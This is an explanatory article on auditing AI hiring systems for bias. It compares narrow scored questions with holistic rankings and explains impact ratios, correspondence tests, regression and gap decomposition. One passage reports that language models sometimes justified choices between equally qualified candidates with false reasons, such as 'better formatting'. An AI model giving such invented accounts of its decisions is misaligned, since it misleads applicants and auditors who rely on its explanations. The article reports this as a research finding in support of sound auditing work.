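# Narrow scoring questions and broad judgements in auditing AI hiring systems for bias

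## What are narrow questions, broad judgements and bias audits?

AI hiring systems rank, score or filter job applicants, often before any person has read the applications. More than 90% of employers in the United States use hiring algorithms, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). Some of the newer systems use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can read a resume and answer questions about it in ordinary language. A bias audit tests whether a system's outputs differ between groups of applicants, such as men and women, and whether the job's requirements justify the difference. Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had a bias audit within the past year. The city's rules define the audit more narrowly, requiring the auditor to compare results between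 groups but not to ask whether the job justifies a difference.

A designer can ask an AI hiring system for a broad judgement of a candidate or for answers to narrow questions. A broad judgement is an overall score, ranking or yes/no verdict that the system produces in a single step. A narrow question concerns one defined property of the candidate, such as years spent managing a team. Each answer, a number or a yes/no, is a sub-score, and a combination rule (a stated formula with weights and cutoffs) turns the sub-scores into a decision. Many people expect the narrow design to be easier to audit for bias because there is more to inspect. Whether they are right depends on which of several things "easier to audit" means.

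### One candidate, three assessments

Take an invented applicant, Nadia Brandt, who wants to run a payroll department of six people. Fifty people have applied.

One system ranks all fifty resumes and puts hers twelfth. If the employer interviews only the top ten, she is not included. Her rank depends on the other forty-nine applicants as well as on her, so the same resume might have come fourth in a weaker pool.

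Another system reads only her resume and gives it a 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. This score doesn't depend on the other applicants, but nobody can tell from it whether she has a strong technical record and little management experience, or the reverse.

A third system answers four questions about her, each on a scale from 0 to 10. It then applies a rule the employer wrote down beforehand, which is to multiply each answer by its weight, add the results, and interview anyone whose total reaches 7.

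| Narrow question | Sub-score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience with payroll software | 9 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Knowledge of payroll tax rules | 8 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Experience of managing a team | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Clarity of writing | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | | | **7.2** |

She gets the interview. If the employer had given payroll software and team management a weight of 0.3 each, her total would have been 6.6 and she would not have been interviewed.

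When a system gives only an overall score, outsiders have to reconstruct weights like these. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Google model rated freelancers for projects on a single scale from 0 to 10 and justified each score in at most two sentences. The researchers regressed the scores on the profiles' characteristics to find out what the model was rewarding. They had built the profiles for this purpose, with convenient combinations of characteristics that an employer's own applicants would not provide.

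The form of the output also affects what an auditor can see. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four language models judge the same resumes in six ways: a yes/no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a label for each qualification (present, absent or unclear), a comparison of two resumes and a ranking of four. When they deleted three required qualifications from a resume for a software engineering job, the average score from one of the models, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When asked for a yes/no, the same model shortlisted both versions every time, so an auditor who saw only those answers would have concluded that the deletions made no difference.

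### Three separate design choices

Nadia's third assessment differs from her second in three respects at once, and a designer can vary each of them without the others.

Studies differ in how narrow their scoring questions are. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) worked with the admissions staff of a master's programme to draw up 396 measures of an application, covering areas such as coursework, grades and work experience. This is about as finely as anyone has divided the task. In *FAIRE*, by contrast, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) asked language models to score resumes on only five dimensions, one of which was "Cultural Fit/Personal Traits". Although the answer is a sub-score, the question calls for an impression of the whole person, which makes it close to a broad judgement.

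A designer also chooses whether to send the model each question in its own request or the whole list at once. Either way, the model gives one answer per question. Wen and colleagues put all five dimensions in one prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tried both arrangements on essays, chatbot replies and other texts, but not resumes. They use separate requests as their main method, even though this takes one request per criterion, because of halo, the influence of an overall impression on scores that are meant to be separate.

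The last choice is who or what produces the total. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which is about grading AI answers rather than applicants, supplies names for the alternatives. Under "explicit aggregation" a model judges each criterion on its own and a formula combines the results. Under "implicit aggregation" the model receives all the criteria with their weights and returns one number. The usual formula is a weighted average,

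total = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where each s is a sub-score and each w its weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), again on AI answers, reports experiments that hold the criteria fixed and change only how they are combined, which would be impossible if the two were really one choice. It also points out a property of the weighted average that matters for hiring: a good result on easy criteria can make up for failure on a critical one. Nadia's 3 for team management did not sink her application for a job managing a team. A separate minimum for that sub-score would have.

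A formula also doesn't require separate requests. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) describes a system in which a model scores between 16 and 77 criteria in a single request, and a published formula then weights and adds the scores.

Sub-scores therefore don't prove that the overall score was calculated from them. In several hiring experiments, the model chooses the overall score itself. The prompt in *Bias in the Tails* (2026) asks for ratings of competence, agency and "fit", and defines fit as overall suitability for the role, so the model gives its broad judgement alongside two narrower ones. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) sets out criteria for skills, job titles and education, then asks the model for a final score. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and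 colleagues asked for ratings of experience, professionalism and fit from 1 to 5, and separately for an overall hiring recommendation on the same scale. They included the extra ratings mainly because a model tends to give better answers when it works through intermediate steps, and their main analysis used only the recommendation. Because no rule linked the ratings, a candidate could receive 4 on all three and 2 on the overall recommendation.

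Commercial products vary in how they produce an overall score. Oracle's *Create job match scores* defines it as the average of the scores for domain knowledge, relevant experience, role seniority and skills. In Oracle's recruiting software, *Redwood Experience* lets an administrator set the weights for education, experience and other ratings. UKG, which sells workforce software, uses a weighted average of skills, education, work experience and licences. Bullhorn's *Understanding Your Candidate's AI Screening Score* describes several factors that go into one score between 0 and 100. That description fits a formula and a model's overall impression equally well, so an auditor has to ask which one produces the score.

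### Two basic audit tests

The simplest audit compares selection rates. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the system advances 50 of the men and 30 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.3. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so the women's impact ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A low ratio is a sign of adverse impact, which means a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for another, whatever the intent. US agencies use four-fifths, or 0.8, as a rule-of-thumb threshold.

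For systems that give scores instead of selecting people, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In one of its worked examples, a "culture fit" score, 54.3% of 92 men and 44.7% of 76 women are above the median, a ratio of 0.82.

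The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. Bommasani and colleagues therefore combine it with a significance test, which divides the difference between the two selection rates by the variation that chance alone would produce. For 30 of 100 against 50 of 100, the overall selection rate is 0.4 and

z = (0.3 − 0.5) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ −2.9.

The usual threshold for z is 1.96 in either direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men, the impact ratio is still 0.6, but z is only about −0.9, so an auditor could conclude very little.

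In a correspondence test, the tester changes only the signals of group membership in an application and compares the results. Isley and colleagues recount the best-known example, from 2004. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with applications that were identical except for the name, and those with the names "Lakisha" and "Jamal" got significantly fewer callbacks than those with "Emily" and "Greg".

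Gaebler and colleagues applied the method to language models. They started from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, each with a resume and a transcript of recorded interview answers. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, by replacing the name, title and pronouns. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, because a women's college or a historically Black one would have contradicted some of the names. To check that the models could detect the intended identities, they asked them to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched more than 90% of the time. Eight models from 2023 and early 2024 then rated the applications. They rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones, and generally rated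 the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the White ones. Other studies of the period found gaps in the opposite direction, so the direction of the gaps does not generalise. Researchers have since run much larger tests. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) covers fourteen models released up to April 2026, each of which gave one-word callback decisions on 24,024 pairs of profiles for race and 48,048 for gender.

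Isley and colleagues write the quantity that a correspondence test measures as

bias = E[h(T(X, m)) − h(T(X, f))].

X is an application, T(X, m) and T(X, f) are its male and female versions, h is the system's score, and E is the average over all applications. Because the formula takes an average, differences in opposite directions cancel. Roy and colleagues compared Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames, and found no statistically significant effect on scores. Yet one model gave the same IT resume 55 under Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, while another model favoured the surname from the protected group by 23 points on a legal resume. A single pair is not enough to tell whether the surname or unstable scoring caused the difference, but the consequence for the applicant is the same.

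### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

The 0.6 in the worked example could have quite different causes. Suppose the employer's only rule is to advance anyone with at least three years of experience managing a team, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have that experience. The system never receives a name and applies a neutral rule to everybody, but the outcomes are unequal. A correspondence test would find nothing, because changing the name on an application would not change the result.

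Now suppose 50 men and 50 women meet the requirement, but the model marks down 20 of the women because of their names. The impact ratio is again 0.6. This time the model treats otherwise identical applications unequally, and a correspondence test can detect it. Lawyers call this disparate treatment, and use disparate impact for the unequal outcomes of a neutral rule.

A ratio of 1.0 doesn't rule out unequal treatment either. If 70 women had met the requirement and the model had marked down 20 of them, 50 men and 50 women would have advanced.

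Gaebler and colleagues ran into this problem with their real applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating more often than White applicants, but the pattern reversed when the researchers counted everyone rated 4 or 5. The figures were imprecise, and the researchers could not tell from them whether the model was biased or the groups differed in their qualifications, so they ran the correspondence test.

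A correspondence test covers only the signals that the tester thought to change. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and the models could still infer race and gender from what was left. A feature that carries information about group membership without naming it is called a proxy. Some screening methods also have no name to swap. Bommasani and colleagues studied a company, pymetrics, that screened applicants by how they played online games, and found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one position in ten.

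Whether unequal outcomes are a fault depends on validity, the extent to which a score measures what the job requires. If three years of management experience makes someone a better payroll manager, the employer has a reason to require it. If not, the rule shuts out more women than men without a job-related reason. Equal selection rates do not establish validity, because choosing by coin toss would, on average, pass both audit tests and still choose badly. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose two minimum conditions. A candidate who has all of another's relevant qualifications and more should rank higher, and candidates with the same relevant qualifications should count as equal, whatever their other differences. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate 96% of the time on pairs of resumes they built so that one candidate was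 known to be better. Applying these conditions requires first deciding which qualifications are relevant, and the parties to a real dispute often disagree about that.

### Four meanings of "easier to audit"

People who call the narrow design easier to audit may mean any of four things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

They may mean that bias is easier to detect. If so, an auditor with the sub-scores would notice unequal treatment or an unjustified gap that an auditor with only the ranking or the overall score for the same applicants would miss. Or both would notice it, but the auditor with the sub-scores would need fewer applications.

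People who say that narrow questions help in a bias audit may mean that such questions make bias easier to locate. In that case, the auditor already knows there is a gap and wants to trace it to a particular question, weight or cutoff. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for judging AI output, argues similarly that a single score gives no rationale and no basis for a detailed diagnosis. In hiring, the claim holds only if the sub-scores determine the decision and each one reflects the property it is named after.

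An employer who finds a faulty question still has to reword, reweight or drop it, and that change has to shrink the gap. Comparing the system before and after the change, including its validity and its effect on other groups, can show whether the correction worked.

The remaining claim is that the decision is easier to explain to an outsider, such as a rejected applicant, a regulator or a judge. Anyone can check Nadia's 7.2 by hand. But the combination rule doesn't explain why an applicant scored 3 for team management, which that applicant will want to know.

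## What can an auditor learn from a resume ranking alone?

The broad judgement determines who gets an interview, so a wrong one can deny an applicant that opportunity whatever her sub-scores were. An auditor can test a ranking or an overall score by submitting applications and reading the results, without seeing the vendor's code, prompts or weights. The same test works on every system, including those that calculate the result from sub-scores.

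### What outside tests can find

The audit of Texas teaching applications by Gaebler and colleagues is a good model of such a test. To make the eight versions of each application, they drew twenty pairs of first and last names per group from North Carolina's voter records. Using that many names kept any one unusual name from dominating the result. They reported each gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. All the gaps in their charts are within roughly 0.2 standard deviations of zero.

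Gaps of that size can still matter at a cutoff. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and 20% of men score high enough for an interview. If women's scores are 0.1 standard deviations higher on average, about 23% of women reach the same cutoff, and the men's impact ratio is 0.87. If the difference is 0.2, about 26% of women do, and the ratio falls to 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold.

Gaebler and colleagues also checked whether the gaps depended on the details of the prompt. Using one model, GPT-3.5, they reworded the prompt four times, left out the interview transcripts, replaced the Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, and told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination. The general pattern persisted each time.

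Outside tests can also measure validity. Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions and had language models write resumes with exactly the required qualifications. They then made a second version of each resume by removing one to three of those qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones, so they knew which resume in each pair was better. When the resumes differed by three qualifications, five of the nine models tested chose correctly at least 95% of the time. When they differed by one, Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate model, chose correctly in 87% of the pairs written by Claude and 93% of those written by Gemini, compared with 44% and 50% for Llama 3.3 70B. Most models' errors were refusals to choose, which would send the pair to a human reviewer. Accuracy was nine percentage points lower on average on real resumes from a Reddit forum, so the results for constructed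 resumes probably overstate accuracy in practice.

The same method can test signals other than names. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote one nameless resume for each of 100 jobs in Singapore. They then made forty versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that Singaporeans associate with men or women and with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian people. Across all eighteen models combined, resumes with Chinese and Caucasian associations ranked highest and those with Malay and Indian associations lowest, though individual models did not fully agree on the order. Some additions could be relevant to a job, as a robotics club might be to an engineering post. But when the researchers changed only the language listed, for jobs with no language requirement, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tried.

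In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of 2,484 resumes, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short recommendation for each version. They ran each model in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The male and female versions differed in wording as well as name, with words such as "decisive" in the men's resumes and "empathetic" in the women's.

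To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the resumes and paired the male name lines (name, title and pronouns) with the female wording, and the female name lines with the male wording. The male wording raised the salary estimate in every case. The male name line raised it in three of four models with the ordinary recruiter's role and in one of four with the senior expert's role. Where the name line had a clear effect, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap. An auditor can therefore trace part of a gap to its source without sub-scores, if the source is something the auditor can change in the application.

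The studies differ on which groups benefit. Gaebler and colleagues found moderately higher ratings for women and for minority applicants. When Castleman and colleagues had models choose between equally qualified candidates, White men tended to fare worst, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Keita and colleagues found an advantage for men. The studies used different models, cues and tasks, and many of the models are now old, so an employer can't infer from them which groups its own system favors and has to test that system.

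### Why a ranking is hard to diagnose

Nadia Brandt's rank depends on the other applicants, so the effect of any bias on her rank does too. Suppose that changing the name on her application lowers her score by 0.2 points. She might fall from fourth place to ninth if many applicants have similar scores, but she would stay in fourth if the next applicant were a full point behind. Each person who overtakes her gains a place even though their own application is unchanged. If the auditor changes several names at once, these effects combine, and they cannot tell how much of one applicant's fall came from the change to her own name.

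A ranking also discards the size of the differences. When Keita and colleagues converted salary estimates into ranks among the twelve versions of each resume, the six male versions had the six best average ranks and the six female versions had the six worst. An auditor who saw only those ranks could overestimate the gap, because the underlying salaries differed by less than 3%. Depending on the model and role, the male versions received the highest salary only 1.8 to 6.7 percentage points more often than the female versions.

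Shortlisting the top scorers creates a similar problem. Tan and colleagues tested each model in two ways. In direct comparison, the model chose between a resume with added details and the plain version, or called a tie. In "score and shortlist", it scored all 41 versions separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers shortlisted every resume that shared the top score. All 41 had identical qualifications and should have tied, but a typical group had a resume on the shortlist for only about 30% of jobs, because a resume missed the shortlist if it scored even one point below the top. Yet the best- and worst-treated groups were only about six percentage points apart on average, much the same as in direct comparison. Most of the effect of small score differences was therefore not a gap between groups.

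The choice of test also changed the gender results. In the score and shortlist tests, male versions ranked above female ones in all four ethnic groups. In direct comparison, male versions still ranked higher in the Chinese and Caucasian groups, but female versions ranked higher in the Malay and Indian groups. An auditor should therefore test the kind of output the employer uses.

### Written reasons

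A resume ranking doesn't show why the model preferred one candidate, and a written explanation may not either, because a model can write a plausible reason that has nothing to do with its choice. Castleman and colleagues read models' explanations for choices between equally qualified candidates. The models sometimes acknowledged that the candidates were equal, then justified the choice with a false reason, such as "better formatting" when the two resumes were formatted similarly.

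An auditor who read only the recommendations that Keita and colleagues collected would also have had little reason to suspect that names had an effect. When the researchers changed only the name line of the resume, DeepSeek, in the role of an ordinary recruiter, estimated salaries $1,208 higher for men, but its recommendations showed no clear change in how often they described the candidate in warm or assertive terms. Across four models and both roles, only one of sixteen such comparisons of wording was statistically significant, and it went against the stereotype. The researchers could have missed subtler differences, because they requested the recommendation separately from the salary and counted types of adjective.

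Asking for reasons might also help by making the model think before it decides. Tan and colleagues tested this by asking for two or three sentences of reasoning before the verdict or score. The average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly, from 0.065 to 0.072 in direct comparison and from 0.063 to 0.072 in score and shortlist. Some models improved and others got worse, with no statistically significant overall direction. The experiment gives no good evidence that asking for reasons generally makes bias worse, but employers can't rely on it to reduce bias either.

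### Recovering the weights from outside

An auditor can find out what a system rewards without asking it for reasons. The method is to vary the contents of applications independently and measure how the score responds. Take the second system in the payroll example, which gave Nadia a 7 and no explanation. The auditor makes four versions of her resume, with and without payroll software and with and without experience of managing a team, and gets these invented scores:

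| | Knows payroll software | Does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Has managed a team | 8 | 4 |
| Has not managed a team | 7 | 3 |

The versions with software average 7.5 and those without it average 3.5, so knowing the software adds 4 points on average. The versions with team management average 6 and those without it average 5, a difference of 1 point. The auditor now knows that the system gives much more weight to knowing the software than to team management, although nobody has disclosed the weights.

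With more attributes, the auditor uses regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best reproduce the scores:

score = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ + e.

Each x is 1 if the application has a certain attribute and 0 if it doesn't, each b is the number of points that attribute adds, a is the score of an application with none of the attributes, and e is the part of the score the weights don't explain. The attributes have to vary independently. Among real applicants, people with more experience may also charge more and have better references, which makes it hard to tell from a regression which of these the system is rewarding. An auditor who writes the applications can avoid this by using every combination of attributes or by choosing each attribute at random.

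Researchers at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, used every combination. For *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, they built 10,800 profiles of software developers, paired each with 16 project descriptions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score every pair three times. They compared the results with a reference profile, a European man with a master's degree who fitted the project in every respect. The scores had an average of 6.5 and mostly changed for professional reasons:

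| Difference from the reference profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project requires | −2.25 |
| No record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001 |

The effects of the two names were too small to distinguish from zero. The weights accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, so the model behaved much like a fixed formula. The regression also showed that the model marked down freelancers who charged less than the client was offering, which the employer might not have wanted. One of the model's explanations described a low rate as a possible sign of limited experience, but the profiles already stated each freelancer's experience.

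The weights themselves can differ between groups. Suppose that the four payroll resumes score 8, 8, 4 and 4 under a man's name. Lack of management experience then costs a woman a point and a man nothing. To detect this, the auditor adds terms that let the weights differ by group:

score = a + gG + b₁x₁ + d₁(x₁ × G) + … + e.

G is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, g is the group's gap when every x is 0, and d₁ is the extra value, positive or negative, that the system attaches to the first attribute for that group. The Malt researchers found several such differences. Gemini penalised men with Arabic names 0.07 points less than men with European names for inexperience, but about 0.07 points more for having no record on the platform. These differences are small compared with the penalties of 2.25 and 1.2 that everyone faced. When the researchers repeated the experiment with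 copywriters, women's names lowered the score on average, so finding no bias in one occupation doesn't rule it out in another.

An auditor doesn't need hundreds of thousands of scores to use this method. If an attribute is present in half of n random profiles, the margin of error for its weight is roughly

±1.96 × 2s / √n,

where s is the spread of the scores that remains after the regression. In the Malt experiment s was about 0.4, so a thousand profiles would measure such a weight to within about 0.05 points. Measuring the difference between two equally large groups in that weight with the same precision would take about four times as many.

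The recovered weights show an auditor which attributes matter and by how much, which is part of what a table of sub-scores and a combination rule would show. They can also reveal influences that such a table would leave out, such as an Arabic name, because no employer writes a scoring question about that. But the weights describe an average over invented profiles. Nadia can't learn from them whether the system missed the team she managed in 2019 or picked it up and gave it no weight, whereas a sub-score of 3 for team management would show her which judgement to challenge. Like a correspondence test, they cover only the attributes the auditor chose to vary. The system also has no setting for a recovered weight, so to correct one, an employer has to change the prompt or the model and run the experiment again.

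Weights recovered from scores may also be wrong for rankings. In a preliminary test, the Malt researchers had Gemini rank profiles in groups of three. Skills became by far the most important factor, experience and reputation counted for less, and names counted for more than they had in the scores. This is probably because a model that must order similar candidates uses minor details to separate them. An audit of individual scores could therefore miss a problem at an employer that ranks applicants.

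### Looking inside the model

If a model's developer has published its weights (the numbers it learned in training), researchers can also look for bias before it reaches the output. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) recorded the internal activity of three small models as they processed statements typical of experts and of novices. They used the difference between the two averages as a pattern associated with expertise. This pattern can affect hiring decisions. Strengthening it in Gemma-2-2B raised the share of applicants the model would hire for an IT job from 49.6% to 74.6%, and weakening it cut the share to 24.8%.

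The strength of this pattern varied with the race and gender that applicants' names suggested, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups, so an audit of the decisions would have found nothing. It is debatable whether that audit would have missed a bias. No group was measurably worse off, but the same internal differences could affect decisions under another prompt or after further training. The pattern is also not a hidden sub-score for competence, since in Llama-3-8B rejected applicants often scored higher on it than accepted ones.

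### A field test of two products

Commercial products give an outside tester less control than these experiments. The campaign group Privacy International tested two of them, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026 for *Humanless Resources?* (2026). According to the group's *Technical Annex* (2026), the testers signed up for free trials as an employer and posted ten identical advertisements for each of two jobs, legal officer and technologist. They then created ten identical candidates for each job and sent one to each advertisement, which is close to how a real person applies. Afterwards they sent all ten to a single advertisement.

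Both products gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. This is a serious fault in itself, and the testers needed only an ordinary customer's account to demonstrate it. It also makes bias harder to detect. Suppose an application's score typically varies by 5 points from one submission to the next. The difference between two submissions then varies by about 7 points (5 × √2), which would hide a 2-point penalty for a woman's name. Over 100 pairs, the average difference varies by only about 0.7 points, so the penalty would stand out. By contrast, only 2.5% of the pairs in the Malt experiment received different scores on repetition, partly because the researchers had set the model to vary as little as possible, an option that customers of a finished product may not have.

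Privacy International also found that both products gave higher scores to a CV written by ChatGPT than to a human-written one, even though the ChatGPT version left out the names of employers and universities. Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text written by itself or its own model family, might explain this. So might the wording, because ChatGPT had based the CV on the language of the job advertisement. The testers could not tell from the scores alone which of these was the cause, and they found little or no explanation of how either product calculated the scores. Further experiments could have separated the two possibilities, such as testing a CV that a person had written using the advertisement's language.

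In its reply, Talenteria (2026) accepted that its scores may vary somewhat and pointed out that qualified human reviewers also disagree about the same CV. It said it was hard to comment on individual results without the test data and configuration details. The company said it was working to reduce the effect of the variation through clearer scoring criteria based on the job, structured extraction of evidence from CVs, and review by recruiters.

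## How do separate scores let an auditor trace a gap and correct it?

An auditor who sees only overall scores has to run experiments to find out what the system rewards. With the sub-scores and the combination rule, the auditor can calculate how much each answer added to each applicant's total, and how much each question contributed to a gap between two groups.

### Dividing a gap into parts

Suppose a system asks n questions about every applicant and combines the answers in a weighted average, with fixed weights w₁ to wₙ that sum to 1. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The men's average total is therefore w₁ times their average answer to question 1, plus w₂ times their average answer to question 2, and so on. The same is true of the women's. Subtracting the women's average from the men's gives

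G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ,

where G is the gap between the average totals and each g is the gap between the average answers to one question. This is exact, whatever the distribution of the scores and however closely the answers move together. It requires only that every applicant has an answer to every question and that the same weights apply to everyone.

In an invented example, an employer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and its system scores each of them from 0 to 10 on four questions:

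| Question | Weight | Men's average minus women's | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Communication | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Culture fit | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.40** |

Communication and culture fit together have 30% of the weight but account for three quarters of the overall gap. Culture fit has the largest gap of the four scores, but communication contributes more because its weight is twice as large.

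So far the auditor can't tell whether the system treats men and women differently or the applicants themselves differ. To find out, the auditor runs a correspondence test with a male and a female version of every application, and records all four sub-scores. The male versions score no higher on skills or experience, 0.6 points higher on communication and 1.2 points higher on culture fit. The same equation applies to these gaps:

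0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.24.

Names and pronouns account for 0.24 points of the 0.40-point gap, half through the communication score and half through the culture fit score. An auditor with only the total scores could have measured both the 0.40 and the 0.24 using the same applications. The sub-scores also show which questions the names and pronouns affected, and that the skills and experience questions were not among them.

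The other 0.16 points may also be unfair, since some of them could come from proxies the tester left unchanged, such as a women's college or a sports club. The subtraction is also accurate only if a name has about the same average effect on the men's applications as on the women's. If the model penalises female names mainly on weak applications, and one group submitted more of those, the division into 0.24 and 0.16 is only approximate.

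The same method works for individual applicants. Suppose a woman's total is 6.9, the cutoff is 7, and her communication score rises from 6 to 7 under a man's name. Her corrected total is 7.1, so she missed an interview because of the biased score. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, automates this kind of check. Barach tested it on US census records, with a high income standing in for being hired. A model scored each person, then scored them again with their sex, race and age group changed to those of the favoured groups. By reviewing the 1% of decisions with the largest changes, an auditor would find half of the people who had lost a favourable decision because of those attributes. An auditor who chose whom to review by group membership would need to review 32% of decisions to find as many. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the method,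 because Barach used the same rescoring to define who had lost out.

### Four causes and their repairs

Changing only the name from a man's to a woman's lowers the communication score by 0.6 points, so those answers are biased. The employer can rewrite the question to leave less room for impressions, for instance by asking whether the cover letter contains errors that obscure its meaning, and then repeat the correspondence test. If the new question eliminates the 0.6-point difference, the communication gap falls to 0.3 and the total gap to 0.28. A question on which everyone scored 5 would also pass that test, so the employer must check that better writers still score higher. It can do this with pairs of applications whose correct order is known, like those Castleman and colleagues built for whole resumes.

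When the male and female versions differ in both names and adjectives, the auditor can trace a biased answer further by scoring all four combinations of name and wording, as Keita and colleagues did for salary estimates. The average effects of the name and the wording then add up exactly to the whole gap. The employer can hide the name from the model if the name is responsible, but if the adjectives are responsible, the question has to direct the model to what the applicant has done.

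A question can also be irrelevant to the job, and a correspondence test can't reveal this. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, give the example of *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. The rule was the same for Black and White employees, so changing an employee's apparent race would not have changed the outcome. But a diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the work, and Black employees were less likely to have one, partly because of discrimination in schools. To find evidence of irrelevance, an auditor has to study the job, for example by analysing its tasks or comparing employees' scores with their later performance.

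If the culture fit question fails this test, the employer should drop it. That removes 0.12 points from the gap and leaves 0.28, but the remaining weights add up to only 0.9. Dividing each of them by 0.9 restores the original scale, and the gap is then 0.28 / 0.9 = 0.31. In general, dropping a question with weight w and gap g changes the total gap from G to

(G − wg) / (1 − w),

which is smaller than G only if g is larger than G. Dropping the skills question would raise the gap from 0.40 to 0.60, even though men score higher on skills, because its weight would pass to questions with larger gaps.

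A relevant question can still have an unjustified weight. Suppose an analysis of the job justifies a weight of 0.1 for communication and 0.5 for skills. With those weights the gap is 0.32. The employer should also check how widely the scores vary, because a question's influence depends on that spread as well as its weight. Suppose communication has a weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 2 points, while skills has a weight of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Communication then moves applicants up and down the list twice as much as skills does (0.2 × 2 against 0.4 × 0.5).

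Finally, the applicants may really differ. Women in the example score 0.2 points lower on experience, and changing their names makes no difference. Someone can count the years of experience in a sample of applications and convert the counts to the same scale. If the counts also give a gap of 0.2, the system has measured a real difference. If they give a gap of 0.05, the other 0.15 is a scoring error that the correspondence test missed, perhaps because the model misreads part-time work. In other words,

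gap in the answers = gap in the property + gap in the errors.

This check is a strong argument for narrow questions about facts. Nobody can count culture fit.

An employer can check scores for properties that people can't count by comparing them with later job performance. If a question underrates women, women hired with a score of 6 should later outperform men hired with the same score, provided that managers rate both fairly. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) cites research showing that such discrepancies are rare in personnel selection, and that when they occur, scores tend to overpredict the performance of minority applicants. That research dates from 2022, so an employer can't assume that the same is true of a language model's answers today.

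When a gap in scores reflects a real difference between groups, rewriting the question to hide it would make the answers less accurate. The employer can instead advertise more widely, offer training or reconsider how much experience the job needs. The difference may still have an unfair origin. Bohren and colleagues had real hiring managers rate invented resumes for entry-level jobs. Some resumes had White-sounding names, and others had Black-sounding names with equivalent work experience. Another set had Black-sounding names and the work experience that Black applicants would have had after facing the discrimination measured in an earlier field study. The managers rated this last set about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the resumes with White-sounding names. The name alone made only a small, statistically insignificant difference, so nearly all of the gap came from work experience.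 An auditor of those ratings would correctly record a difference in experience, even though earlier employers' discrimination had caused it.

The published version, *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025), adds an experiment on recommendation letters, which found that differences in how letters describe men and women can disadvantage women in science and engineering hiring. A scoring question about communication or teamwork that draws on such letters could pass on the letter writers' bias even if the model treats every letter alike.

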